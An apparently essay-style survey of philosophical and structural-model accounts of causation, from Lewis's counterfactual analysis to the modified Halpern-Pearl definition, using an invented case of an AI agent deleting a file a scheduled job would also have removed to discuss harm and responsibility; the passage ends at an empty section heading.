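# Counterfactual and non-causal accounts of causal influence, and their use in judging the harm and impact of AI systems

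## Causal influence, counterfactuals and what a reduction would be

Causal claims include "a drought caused a famine", "drowsy driving causes crashes" and "how much water a plant gets influences how tall it grows". Philosophers have argued since at least David Hume, in the eighteenth century, about what makes such claims true. Much of the argument is about whether causal claims can be reduced, that is, defined in terms that do not themselves presuppose causal facts. The candidates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) include probabilities, regularities, processes, mechanisms and counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Bertrand Russell, by contrast, denied in 1912 that there are any causal relations.

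The dispute has practical consequences. We need an account of what it is for one thing to cause another in order to judge whether an AI system harmed a user, what side effects it had, or which of several agents caused an accident. The available accounts disagree, sometimes about very simple cases.

### Tendencies and actual causes

The claim about the drought concerns an actual cause, which is an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, here one famine. Philosophers also call this a "token" or "singular" cause. The claim about drowsy driving describes a general tendency, not a particular crash. The claim about the plant connects two variables, which are things that can take different values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "influence" for that relation.

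Actual causes do not always match general tendencies. Suppose a golfer hits a ball into a tree and it rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused this hole-in-one, but hitting trees does not cause holes-in-one in general. In the philosopher Ellery Eells's example of the reverse, drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever drunk one. Some philosophers, including David Lewis, have treated general claims as summaries of particular ones. Hume and John Stuart Mill started from the general regularity and derived the particular case from it. Eells thought neither was more basic and analysed them separately. If he was right, a successful reduction of tendencies could leave actual causes unreduced.

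Tendencies and actual causes are easily confused. A test that counts how many out of a thousand runs of an AI agent end with a lost file measures a tendency. The owner of one lost file wants to know the actual cause of that loss, which can't be determined from the count alone.

### Structural causal models and the file example

Most current work on both kinds of claim uses structural equations, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), now dominate the discussion. A structural causal model consists of variables, an equation giving each one's value from its direct causes, and background conditions fixed outside the model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write it as a list of four things, ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. U is the set of background variables and V the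 set of variables that the model explains. F contains one function for each member of V, so that

vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the variable's direct causes in V (its "parents") and uᵢ for the background conditions that bear on it. P(U) is a probability distribution over the background. If no variable is, through some chain, a cause of itself, then settling the background settles everything else.

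These equations have a direction, which ordinary algebra lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not), and the meat cooks according to the flame. An intervention sets a variable to a value by replacing its equation and leaving the other equations alone. Suppose the gas is on high and the meat is coming out well done. If we intervene to set the flame to low, the meat comes out rare, but the gas stays on high because the flame does not appear in the equation for the gas. An intervention on a variable can therefore change its effects but not its causes. The method assumes that one equation can fail while the rest keep working, a property called modularity, which critics such as Nancy Cartwright have disputed.

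Here is an invented case, the file example, which is small enough to try on very different accounts of causation. An AI agent clearing space on a company's server deletes a file at noon. A scheduled job, which somebody else set up weeks earlier, would have deleted the same file a minute later. By five past twelve the file is gone and its owner has no copy. The variables take the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

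- A: the agent deletes (it issues the command)
- B: the job is scheduled
- DA: the agent's command removes the file, with DA = A
- DB: the job removes the file, with DB = B and not DA
- L: the file is lost, with L = DA or DB

The equation for DB contains "not DA" because the job can only remove a file that is still there. Conditions outside the model fix A and B, and in fact both are 1. The four possible settings are these:

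| A | B | DA | DB | L | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | what happened |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no deletion by the agent |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no scheduled job |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |

This new story has the same equations that *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) uses for an old example of Lewis's, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. The agent corresponds to Suzy and the job to Billy.

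Lawyers test for a but-for cause, an event without which the outcome would not have occurred. If we intervene to set A to 0, L is still 1 (second row of the table), so the agent's deletion was not a but-for cause of the loss. Yet most people would say that the agent deleted the file and the job did nothing. This is a case of preemption, in which one event brings about an outcome that another event would otherwise have brought about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the judgement that the preempting event is a cause is nearly universal. Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens dissent.

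This result depends partly on the choice of variables. If we leave out DA and DB and write L = A or B, every entry for A, B and L in the table stays correct. But A and B then play interchangeable roles, so no definition based only on the equations and the values could count the agent as a cause but not the job. In *Causes and Explanations*, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl accepted that one event can cause another in one structural model but not in a closely related one. They called this "a feature of our model, not a bug", since it moves the argument to which model better represents the situation. That is a fair reply as long as people can agree on the better model. In the file example they probably can, because the server's log would record which process removed the file.

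This deletion raises several questions about AI systems. Did the agent harm the owner, who was going to lose the file anyway? Should an engineer who wants agents with few side effects count the deletion as one, if the server has the same files at five past twelve either way? Who is responsible for the loss, the people who deployed the agent or the person who scheduled the job?

### Seeing, doing and imagining

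Pearl, the computer scientist most closely associated with these models, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). The first is association, which can be found from data alone. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The second is intervention, which concerns what would happen if someone took an action. The answers at this level are interventional quantities, which are probabilities or averages of outcomes under that action, and experiments can in principle estimate them. The third level is counterfactuals.

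In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the answer differs at each level. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. If they take a drug, resistant patients survive and the others die. Without the drug, resistant patients survive with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.3. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with a symptom that only resistant people show.

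Intervening to give everybody the drug lowers survival to 25%, compared with 40% when nobody gets it. The records alone make the drug look excellent, since 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. That comparison is misleading because the doctors were choosing to treat the people whom the drug would help.

Now take a patient who went without the drug and died. Would the drug have saved her? The calculation has three steps.

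1. Infer the background conditions from what happened. Before anyone knew her fate, the chance that she was resistant was 25%. Resistant patients usually got the drug, and those who didn't usually lived, so among the untreated dead only about 2% are resistant.
2. Intervene. Replace the equation for treatment with "treated" and keep the background conditions just inferred.
3. Predict. A treated patient survives only if resistant, so the probability that the drug would have saved her is about 2%.

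The steps are usually called abduction, action and prediction, as in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026). Abduction separates a counterfactual from an ordinary forecast about an intervention, because it carries information from the actual case into the imagined one. Sometimes the actual case provides little information. Suppose the owner of the lost file knows that the agent deleted it but not whether the job was scheduled. She learns nothing about the job from the loss, since the agent's deletion was enough to produce it. The probability that the file would have survived without the agent is therefore the probability she already gave to there being no job.

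The procedure needs deterministic equations, with all the randomness in the background conditions. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) argues that this is not always possible, because even some simple cases yield probabilistic causal models that can't be extended into a deterministic model with only realistic variables. If so, the three steps don't give the meaning of every counterfactual, though they still work for the file example, whose equations are deterministic.

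### Why a lower level does not fix a higher one

Bareinboim and colleagues use an example with two fair coins to show that unlimited records may not be enough to work out the effects of interventions, and that unlimited experiments may not be enough to work out counterfactuals.

In the first world, one coin flip determines whether a patient gets a treatment and another determines whether she recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In the records, treatment and recovery are independent, and each has probability one half.

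In the second world, a patient gets the treatment when the two coins match. She recovers if the first coin lands heads. She also recovers if she is treated when the first coin lands tails and the second heads. Without intervention this never happens, because patients whose coins differ don't get the treatment. So the records look exactly like those of the first world. But if everybody is treated, three quarters recover instead of half.

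In the third world, one coin again decides who gets the treatment. Treated patients recover if the other coin lands heads, and untreated patients recover if it lands tails. In a trial, half of each group would recover, as in the first world. Consider a patient who took the treatment and died. In the first world, she would have died without it as well. In the third world, her coin must have landed tails, so she would have lived without it. The probability that the treatment made the difference is therefore 0 in the first world and 1 in the third, even though no record or experiment on these variables can distinguish the two worlds.

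Such cases are typical. The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues implies that a structural causal model drawn at random, from any smooth distribution over such models, has zero probability of being one in which a lower level settles a higher one. There are exceptions. For example, if a fair coin sets X and Y copies X, observation and experiment together fix all the counterfactuals. Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that lower levels still generally fail to settle higher ones when the order in time of the variables is known, and that statistical methods cannot verify any assumption that would in general justify inferring counterfactuals from experiments.

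I think most reductionists would reply that all this doesn't prove causation is irreducible, and that is a good reply.

The theorem compares structural causal models over the same variables, and "lower level" means probabilities over those variables. A definition of causation may also draw on other facts, such as the laws of nature or the detailed physical state of each patient, and the theorem does not apply to such a definition. A stricter reductionist could deny that the first and third worlds really differ. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that the statistician Philip Dawid has questioned whether the counterfactual level is meaningful.

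### Three things people mean by reduction

*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) says that the levels of Pearl's hierarchy "cannot be reduced" to the ones below. By this it means that lower-level information does not in general answer higher-level questions. Philosophers who call causation irreducible usually mean something else. The word "irreducible" can express at least three different claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

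One claim is that causal statements can be defined in non-causal terms. Counterfactual theories of causation are the best-known attempt to do this. They hold that "c caused e" means, roughly, that if c had not occurred, e would not have occurred. This is a reduction in the strict sense, provided that the defining terms have no causal content.

Another claim is that causal talk can be represented in a different formalism. Halpern and Pass do this for actual causes. In simplified form, their definition makes A a cause of B if both happened and, with some other fact held fixed, B would not have happened without A (A must also contain nothing superfluous). Unlike the older version, this definition does not mention structural equations, so it works in any formalism that supplies its own counterfactuals. It also covers causes that the older version could not express, such as "one or other of these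 events" or somebody's beliefs. Statisticians also translate between notations. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, treat graphs, structural equations and potential outcomes (the outcomes a person would have under each possible treatment) as three frameworks for one science, and they hold that this science requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. Translating between the frameworks can be very useful, but it does not remove those assumptions.

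The remaining claim, that people can infer causal facts from non-causal data, is often true. Ibeling and Icard mention a case where passive observation is enough to recover the whole model: the background influences on different variables are independent, the equations are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve. This shows how to find causes given some assumptions about how the mechanisms work, but it doesn't show what causes are, just as inferring fire from smoke doesn't show that fire is a kind of smoke. Conversely, a correct definition of causation might not help people discover causes.

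A proposed reduction of causation fails if anything it takes as primitive is itself causal. Structural causal models fail this test because they take as given which variables go on the right-hand side of each equation, and that is a list of direct causes. Interventions also presuppose causal facts, because an intervention replaces one of these equations and assumes that the others still hold. This is not an objection to using the models, since their users need not claim to reduce causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that its account of them does not define "cause", and Bareinboim and colleagues note that they do not intend their notion of manipulation as a reduction. A separate question is what the equations describe in the world, and McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* quotes the complaint that philosophers have done relatively little to clarify this.

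Counterfactuals computed by the three steps have the same problem, because their answers come from the equations. Anyone who wants to reduce causation to counterfactuals therefore has to find something else that makes the counterfactuals true. In 1973, Lewis proposed the similarity of other possible worlds to the actual one.

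## Causation as counterfactual dependence

Lewis started from an idea most people would accept, that a cause makes a difference and at least some of its effects would not have happened without it. He spelled this out using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Lewis believed that other possible worlds are as real as this one, but his account doesn't require that belief, and most philosophers who use the account don't share it.

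### Lewis's 1973 analysis

Lewis called one possible world closer than another if it is more like the actual world. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. (It is also trivially true when A is impossible.) Roughly, we imagine the smallest change that would make A true and ask whether C would then be true too.

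Lewis then defined causal dependence between distinct events c and e that both occurred. Event e causally depends on c if and only if e would not have occurred had c not occurred. This is the but-for test used in law, plus an account of what makes the counterfactual true. Two events are distinct if they are not the same event, neither is part of the other, and neither implies the other. Without the requirement that events be distinct, writing "rr" would count as a cause of writing "Larry".

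Whether one event depends on another is determined by which worlds count as close. A falling barometer does not cause the storm that follows, but the storm would seem to depend on it if we reasoned that, had the barometer not fallen, the air pressure would have been high and no storm would have come. People do sometimes reason this way, from an event back to its causes and then forward again. Lewis called such counterfactuals "backtracking" and excluded them. In the worlds he counted as close, history stays as it was until just before the barometer falls. Then a small violation of the actual laws of nature, which he called a miracle, keeps the needle still. The pressure is still low in those worlds and the storm still comes, so the storm does not depend on the barometer.

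Lewis could have stipulated that the past stays fixed, but he did not want to rule out by definition causes that come after their effects. He tried instead to derive the fixed past from rules of similarity that do not mention the direction of time. Under these rules, a close world has no big, varied miracles and matches the actual world exactly over as large a region as possible. It may contain a small local miracle if that allows a large region of match.

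Adam Elga tested these rules in 2000 on the case of Gretta, who cracks an egg at eight o'clock and fries it. If she had not cracked it, she would not have fried it. Lewis thought that one miracle could prevent the cracking, but that many would be needed to also keep everything from a few minutes past eight exactly as it was, because the cracking leaves many traces, including the shell in the bin and Gretta's memory. Elga replied that one small miracle is enough in both cases. If we move a few molecules at 8.05 and run the laws backwards from there, the egg sits in the pan, cooling and then rotting as we go further back. In normal time order, a rotten egg slowly becomes fresh and Gretta eats it. This is extremely improbable, but it needs no further miracle, because the traces do not strictly entail that anyone cracked an egg.

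Elga's objection is strong. If it succeeds, Lewis's rules don't explain why effects depend on causes and not the reverse. A defender then has to explain this direction another way, for example through statistical mechanics, without relying on causal facts. The verdicts on ordinary cases stay the same as long as we hold the past fixed somehow.

In the file example, the closest worlds without the agent's deletion match ours until just before noon, and they still contain the scheduled job. So the loss does not causally depend on the deletion.

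### What chains can repair

Lewis knew in 1973 that causation can occur without dependence. He therefore defined c as a cause of e if a chain of actual events leads from c to e, with each event after the first causally depending on the one before.

In the standard illustration, two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him. The second sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire. The death doesn't depend on the first assassin's taking aim, since the second would have fired if she had not. But her bullet's being in mid-air does depend on her taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has given up. The ban on backtracking rules out the reasoning that without the bullet she would never have aimed, and so he would have fired. A chain of dependence therefore runs from her aim to the bullet to the death, and no such chain runs from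 the second assassin.

This is early preemption, in which the backup is stopped before the main process finishes. Suppose we change the file example so that the agent queues its command at 11:58, the scheduler detects this and cancels the job at 11:59, and the command runs at noon. By noon nothing else is going to remove the file, so the loss depends on the command running, which depends on the agent having queued it.

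In the original example, the job is still waiting at noon, so if any stage of the agent's deletion had been missing, however late, the job would still have removed the file a minute later. The loss depends on none of the stages, so no chain of dependence connects the agent's action to the loss. Lewis called cases like this, where the effect itself stops the backup, late preemption. On the 1973 analysis, neither the agent nor the job caused the loss, which is clearly wrong about the agent.

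Chains also do not help with overdetermination, where several events each suffice for an outcome and all of them occur. If two agents delete the file at the same instant, the loss depends on neither deletion. This did not trouble Lewis, because people are unsure whether to call each deletion a cause or only the pair, and he did not think a theory had to settle what common opinion leaves open. That is reasonable for a philosopher analysing a concept, but a court may have to settle the question.

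### Is causation transitive?

Defining causes by chains makes causation transitive, so if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e. Some cases are awkward for this view. In one of Ned Hall's, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and walks on unhurt. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to be able to walk on, but it sounds absurd to say that the boulder caused him to walk on. In a case of Douglas Ehring's, Jones throws potassium salts into a fire, and the flame turns purple and then ignites something nearby. The salts caused the purple flame, which caused the ignition, but the salts seem to have had nothing to do with the ignition.

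The case of the salts has a good solution. The salts caused the flame to be purple rather than yellow, but the presence of a flame, whatever its color, caused the ignition. The effect in the first link is not the cause in the second, so the two links do not form a causal chain. L. A. Paul put the point in terms of aspects of events, and Cei Maslen in terms of contrasts.

The boulder case is harder, because the hiker's ducking is the same event in both links. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, accepted that in such cases the first event causes the last. He thought that people resist this because they confuse what boulders generally do to hikers with what this one did, or because they go back to requiring but-for dependence, even though preemption cases show that causation doesn't require it. He added that historians trace chains of causes and conclude, without further checks, that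 the beginning caused the end. They do, but they also choose which chains to write down, and it's hard to imagine one listing the boulder among the reasons why the hiker finished his walk. Lewis needed transitivity to deal with preemption, but a theory that dealt with preemption in some other way could deny that the boulder was a cause.

### From whether to when and how

One response to late preemption is that without the agent, the file would have been lost at 12:01 instead of noon. That would have been a different loss, so the actual loss did depend on the agent. Lewis rejected this because people don't normally treat events as so fragile that a change of time makes them different events. He once postponed a seminar from October to December instead of cancelling it, because he wanted the same event to take place.

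For a time Lewis preferred another idea, quasi-dependence. If the same deletion happened on a server with no scheduled job, the loss would depend on the agent's command. The process from command to loss is the same in itself on both servers, so if it is causal on one, it should be causal on the other. This correctly counts the command as a cause of the loss, but it assumes that whether a process is causal depends only on the process and the laws of nature. Lewis came to think this was false. In another of Hall's examples, a fighter pilot shoots down an interceptor that would have shot down a bomber, and the bomber destroys its target. The bombing depends on what the pilot did, although nothing travels from the dogfight to the target. That dependence would disappear if the interceptor had been about to receive an order to return to base, which is a fact about neither the dogfight nor the bomber.

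Jonathan Schaffer described a new type of preemption, called trumping, that also posed a problem for Lewis. A sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. Soldiers obey the higher rank, so the major's order caused the advance. But the process that began with the sergeant's order may not have been interrupted. If so, it is just like a process in which a sergeant gives the order alone and the soldiers obey him, so quasi-dependence wrongly counts the sergeant's order as a cause too.

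Lewis's last theory, published in 2000, considers when and how an event occurs as well as whether it occurs. An alteration of an event is a version of it, or of something very like it, with an exact time and manner. Lewis declined to say at what point an alteration becomes a different event. Event c influences event e if there is a substantial range of alterations of c, not too distant from what actually happened, for which the alterations of e that would have occurred are not all the same. c causes e if a chain of influence runs from c to e. Lewis compared this to finding out how a machine works by wiggling one part and seeing what else wiggles.

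The soldiers would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!", but they would still have advanced if the sergeant had. In the file example, the file would have disappeared ten seconds earlier if the agent had issued its command ten seconds earlier, while the same change to the job would have made no difference. So the agent influenced the loss and the job did not.

This has two serious problems. One is the phrase "not too distant". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the sergeant would also have had some influence if he had shouted first and shouted something else, so Lewis has to exclude that alteration as too distant. In the file example, the one-minute gap lets him exclude distant alterations and still consider a substantial range. But suppose the job was due one millisecond after the agent's command. If we consider changes of up to a second in either direction,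 the two commands have almost the same influence on when the file disappears. Lewis accepted that a backup with roughly as much influence as the main cause is really a joint cause, so he would have to count the job as a joint cause. Yet the server's log would show that the agent removed the file and the job found nothing there. Lewis could avoid this result by considering only changes of less than a millisecond, but that is hardly a substantial range.

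The other problem is that far too many things count as influences. In Jonathan Bennett's example, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influenced the fire, but Bennett thought common sense would call it a cause of the delay and not of the fire. Similarly, if a backup program kept the disk busy and delayed the agent's deletion of the file by half a second, the program influenced the loss of the file. Lewis replied that we may ignore tiny influences, just as we call a box empty when it has a little dust in it. He accepted that larger influences are causes. On his view, the doctors who treated the outlaw Ned Kelly's wounds, and so kept him alive to be hanged, were joint causes of the death Kelly actually died.

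Lewis's new theory also needed chains, in which one event influences a second and the second influences a third. In a case he took from Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist wants Jones to act in a certain way. She reads his brain, sees that he will, and leaves him alone. If she had seen anything else, she would have taken control and produced the same behaviour. Altering Jones's initial brain state therefore makes no difference to what he does. Lewis still wanted to count that state as a cause, so he pointed to an intermediate stage, after the neuroscientist has read Jones's brain but before she would have acted. The initial state influences that stage, and that stage influences the behaviour because it is then too late for her to intervene. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, argues that a counterexample of Hall's has no such stepwise influence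 and is therefore a better argument against Lewis than one of Schaffer's. If so, appealing to chains does not save the influence theory in every case of this type.

The account so far assumes determinism. For chancy events, Lewis had earlier proposed that e depends on c if the chance of e would have been much lower without c, but he later found a counterexample. Terrorists put unreliable bombs on Flights 13 and 17, and only the one on Flight 13 goes off. The next day's headline is "Airline bomb disaster". The bomb on Flight 17 made that headline more likely but did not cause it. Lewis wanted to require that a cause raise the chance of the chain by which the effect was actually caused, but he admitted that this would make the definition circular, and he had no replacement to offer.

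### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl instead kept the but-for test but allowed us to hold some facts fixed when applying it, using a structural causal model to work out what follows. *Causes and Explanations* describes the aim as using general causal knowledge, which the model's equations contain, to find the causes of particular events. The definition is therefore not meant to reduce causation to non-causal facts. Halpern and Pearl published versions of it in 2001 and 2005, and Halpern alone proposed a simpler one in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

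Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, restate the conditions of this modified definition. Let X be one or more variables whose actual values are x, and let φ be the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually hold.
- **AC2.** There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and some other setting x′ of X, such that if we set X to x′ while holding W at w, φ does not hold.
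- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

In symbols, AC2 requires that (M, u) ⊨ W = w and (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. M is the model, u stands for the background conditions, and the square brackets contain the interventions. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test.

In the file example, the outcome is L = 1. The actual values are A = 1, B = 1, DA = 1 and DB = 0.

| We set | We hold fixed | DA | DB | L |
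|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 0 | DB = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B = 0 | nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B = 0 | any of A, DA and DB | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the job removes the file when the agent does not, so the loss has no but-for dependence on the agent's deletion. In the second row, we hold fixed the fact that the job did not remove the file, and the file survives. The agent's deletion therefore meets AC2. It meets AC1 because A and L are both 1, and AC3 because a single variable has no smaller part that could meet AC1 and AC2. So the deletion is an actual cause of the loss. The job is not an actual cause, because the loss does not depend on it whichever facts we hold fixed.

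In the second row, the server breaks its own rules, because the job finds the file and yet leaves it alone. The row does not show what would have happened if the agent had refrained. It is meant to isolate the process that actually led to the loss. *Causes and Explanations* has a similar case, in which two fires are heading for a house and the first burns it down. The house's burning depends on the first fire if we suppose that firefighters would have arrived after the first fire but before the second.

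If we allow such suppositions without restriction, too many things will count as causes. For example, if we suppose that the agent did nothing, the loss depends on the job. Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions used an extra condition to rule out suppositions like this one. The modified definition doesn't need that condition, because it lets us hold variables only at their actual values, and the agent did act.

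The definition does not make causation transitive, so it can also give the expected result in the boulder example. Let R be 1 if the boulder falls, let the hiker duck if and only if it falls (D = R), and let him walk on if there is no boulder or he ducks (S = not R or D). When the boulder falls, he would not have walked on without ducking, so ducking is a cause of his walking on. But if we set R to 0, he walks on whether or not we hold D at 1. So the boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to walk on, but the boulder did not cause him to walk on.

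Under the modified definition, neither of two simultaneous deletions is a cause by itself, because the other is enough for the loss. Setting both to 0 saves the file, so the pair is the cause and each deletion is part of it. Under both earlier versions, each deletion is a cause, since Halpern proved that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the earlier ones. He remarked that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under the modified definition.

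### Choosing the variables

These verdicts depend on the model. The simpler model of the file example omits DA and DB, so there is no DB to hold at 0, and the agent's deletion alone is no longer a cause. Instead, the cause is the deletion together with the scheduled job, as it would be if both had removed the file at the same instant. Without variables for which process removed the file, the model represents preemption and overdetermination in the same way.

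Changing the outcome variable can also change whether the command counts as a but-for cause. Suppose we replace L with a variable for the time of the loss, which can be noon, 12:01 or never. Without the agent's command, the loss would have happened at 12:01, so the command is a plain but-for cause of the loss at noon. An owner who needed the file at thirty seconds past noon would have good reason to use this variable.

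What counts as a cause also depends on which values the variables can take. If we record only whether each officer shouted "Advance!", the sergeant and the major count as equal parts of one cause. If each variable can also take the value "Retreat!", the major's order becomes a but-for cause of the advance, and the sergeant's order is not a cause at all. The extra value plays the same role as alterations in Lewis's theory. Lewis needed a rule about which alterations are too distant, and people who use structural models make a similar decision when they choose the values.

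Halpern wrote that he knew of no convincing way to show that any definition of actual causation is the right one, and that we can hope to show at most that a definition is useful. Choosing a model is especially hard when nobody knows what happened between the candidate causes and the outcome, as with the soldiers.

Applying the definition also takes a lot of computation. AC2 requires searching through sets of variables to hold fixed. For A in the file example there are eight sets worth trying, but with forty variables there are about a trillion. AC3 then requires that the same search fail for every smaller candidate cause. In general, deciding whether something is an actual cause under the modified definition is DP-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem of deciding both that one search has a solution and that another has none, where proposed solutions are easy to check. No known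 method solves all such problems quickly. This is the worst case, however, and AC3 requires no extra computation when the candidate cause is a single variable.

### Normality, contrasts and histories of actions

Suppose a gardener fails to water someone's flowers and they die. The Queen did not water them either. If she had, they would have lived, so her omission passes the but-for test and is also a cause under the modified definition. Most people would blame the gardener and say the Queen had nothing to do with it. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that there must be more to causality than structural equations and added a theory of what normally happens, which counts the gardener's failure as abnormal but not the Queen's. Lewis thought both omissions are causes but only the gardener's is worth mentioning. His view is simpler, and it better suits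 a reduction of causation, because what counts as normal often depends on what people are supposed to do.

Beckers and colleagues add contrasts to causal claims, so that X = x rather than x′ causes φ rather than φ′. For example, the agent's deleting the file rather than leaving it alone caused the file to be lost rather than kept. An event is a cause in the ordinary sense exactly when some such contrast holds, so adding contrasts does not change which events are causes. It makes explicit what the cause and the effect are each compared with, which Beckers and colleagues need for their definition of harm.

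Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, change the test itself. The situation calculus is a logic in which the state of the world results from a sequence of actions, each with conditions under which it is possible. To find the cause of an outcome, they remove an initial stretch of the actual history of actions, then go through the remaining actions in order and delete any that have become impossible. For example, if the removed stretch included a robot picking up a cup, the later action of dropping it would be deleted. The removed stretch is a cause if the outcome no longer holds at the end, the outcome held in the actual history from the end of that stretch onwards, and no smaller stretch meets these conditions. The test has no step that corresponds to holding DB at 0. Liu and Belle present this as a simple account, obtained by leaving out some features of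 earlier definitions, and do not claim it is strictly better than the alternatives.

What it counts as the cause in the file example depends on how we describe the job. If a file can be deleted only when it exists, the job never acted, and the history contains only the agent's deletion. Removing that deletion leaves the file intact, so it is the cause. If instead the job can run whether or not the file exists, and removes the file if it is there, the history is the agent's deletion followed by the job's run. Removing only the agent's deletion doesn't save the file, because the job still runs and deletes it. We have to remove both actions, so the cause is the two together, even though the job's run did nothing.

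## Whether counterfactuals already presuppose causal facts

To work out what would have happened without the agent's deletion, we kept the fact that somebody had scheduled the job, but not the fact that the job left the file alone. If we had kept both, we would have concluded that the file would have survived. The obvious justification for keeping only the first is that the agent's deletion stopped the job from removing the file but had no effect on its scheduling weeks earlier. That is a causal claim, which raises the suspicion that counterfactual theories of causation are circular.

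### The circularity argument

The argument has three premises:

1. To evaluate a counterfactual, we have to decide which facts to hold fixed and which to let change.
2. We should hold fixed the facts that do not lie downstream of the change we are imagining.
3. "Downstream of" means "causally influenced by".

If all three are true, evaluating a counterfactual requires causal facts, so defining causation in terms of counterfactuals is circular.

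The premises are more plausible as an account of how people work out counterfactuals than of what makes them true. People can measure temperature with a thermometer even though temperature isn't defined by thermometers. Lewis could similarly accept that people use causal knowledge to judge what would have happened. He needed only a non-causal standard that picks out the same facts to hold fixed. If there is such a standard, the third premise is false.

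### Similarity and the direction of time

Lewis worked out his standard in 1979, partly in reply to an objection from Kit Fine. If Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would presumably have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and nothing happens looks much more like ours. Lewis's two main rules, about big miracles and exact match, don't settle which world is closer. Heitmann (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation*, lists two more rules that Lewis ranked below those two: first avoid small, local violations of the laws, and then maximise approximate match, which may count for little or nothing.

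Schaffer's *Counterfactuals, causal independence* applies this ranking to Nixon. In one world, a small miracle leads him to press the button, and war follows. In another, he presses it, but a second small miracle stops the signal on its way to the bombs. That world has a peaceful future like ours, but the match is only approximate because the press still leaves traces. Avoiding the extra miracle matters more than approximate match, so the world with the war is closer to ours. Lewis thought that restoring an exact match would take a big miracle to erase all the traces.

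None of Lewis's rules mentions causes, so this is the right kind of reply to the circularity argument, but it fails if Elga's objection about the egg is correct. In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga explains why moving a few molecules is enough. When the frying of an egg is run backwards, vibrations in the pan and sound waves in the air must converge, with extraordinary coordination, to throw the egg up into its shell. If we displace a few molecules in the pan, they knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads, and the egg stays where it is. The same is true of milk mixing into coffee and of glasses shattering.

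David Albert and Barry Loewer have tried to repair the account using statistical mechanics. They start from the laws of nature, the hypothesis that the universe began in a very low-entropy (roughly, very orderly) state, and a uniform probability distribution over the microscopic arrangements compatible with that beginning. They evaluate "if A had happened, B would have happened" by going back to the latest time at which the actual large-scale state of the world still gave A a reasonable chance, then calculating the probability of B given that state and A. This requires no miracles, because worlds with the same large-scale state can differ in microscopic detail and so develop differently under the same laws. Worlds full of misleading evidence, such as a shell in the bin when nobody cracked an egg, can be ignored because they are enormously improbable given the low-entropy beginning.

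Heitmann uses this to recover the direction of causation in a medical example. In the example, 270 of 357 patients with low blood pressure took a drug, as did 80 of 343 patients with high blood pressure. He treats these frequencies as the chances for one patient, whose blood pressure was low before she took the drug. Having low rather than high blood pressure raised her chance of taking the drug by about 0.52. Taking the drug had no effect on her blood pressure, because her blood pressure was already settled at the last moment when she could still have declined the drug. If the drug comes first, the same method gives an effect of the drug on blood pressure, but no effect of blood pressure on taking the drug.

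This is the most promising non-causal basis for counterfactuals so far, though Heitmann says it is far from obvious that his test for causal influence is fully reductive. When several variables are connected, someone has to specify which counterfactuals to consider, which is hard to do without mentioning the surrounding causal structure. He proposes finding overall effects first, then using them to identify the intermediate variables to hold fixed.

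Events after the change create another difficulty. Suppose that a minute after the agent deletes the file, a truly random device in another city picks the number 7 out of ten. Most people would say the device would still have picked 7 if the agent had left the file alone, because the deletion had nothing to do with it. On the statistical account, the chance of a 7 would have been one in ten. To get the ordinary answer, we would have to hold fixed whatever is causally independent of the deletion, which makes the account circular again. But someone who only wants to reduce causal influence can accept the statistical answer, because the chance is one in ten with or without the deletion, which is enough to show that the deletion had no influence.

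### Can the circle be harmless?

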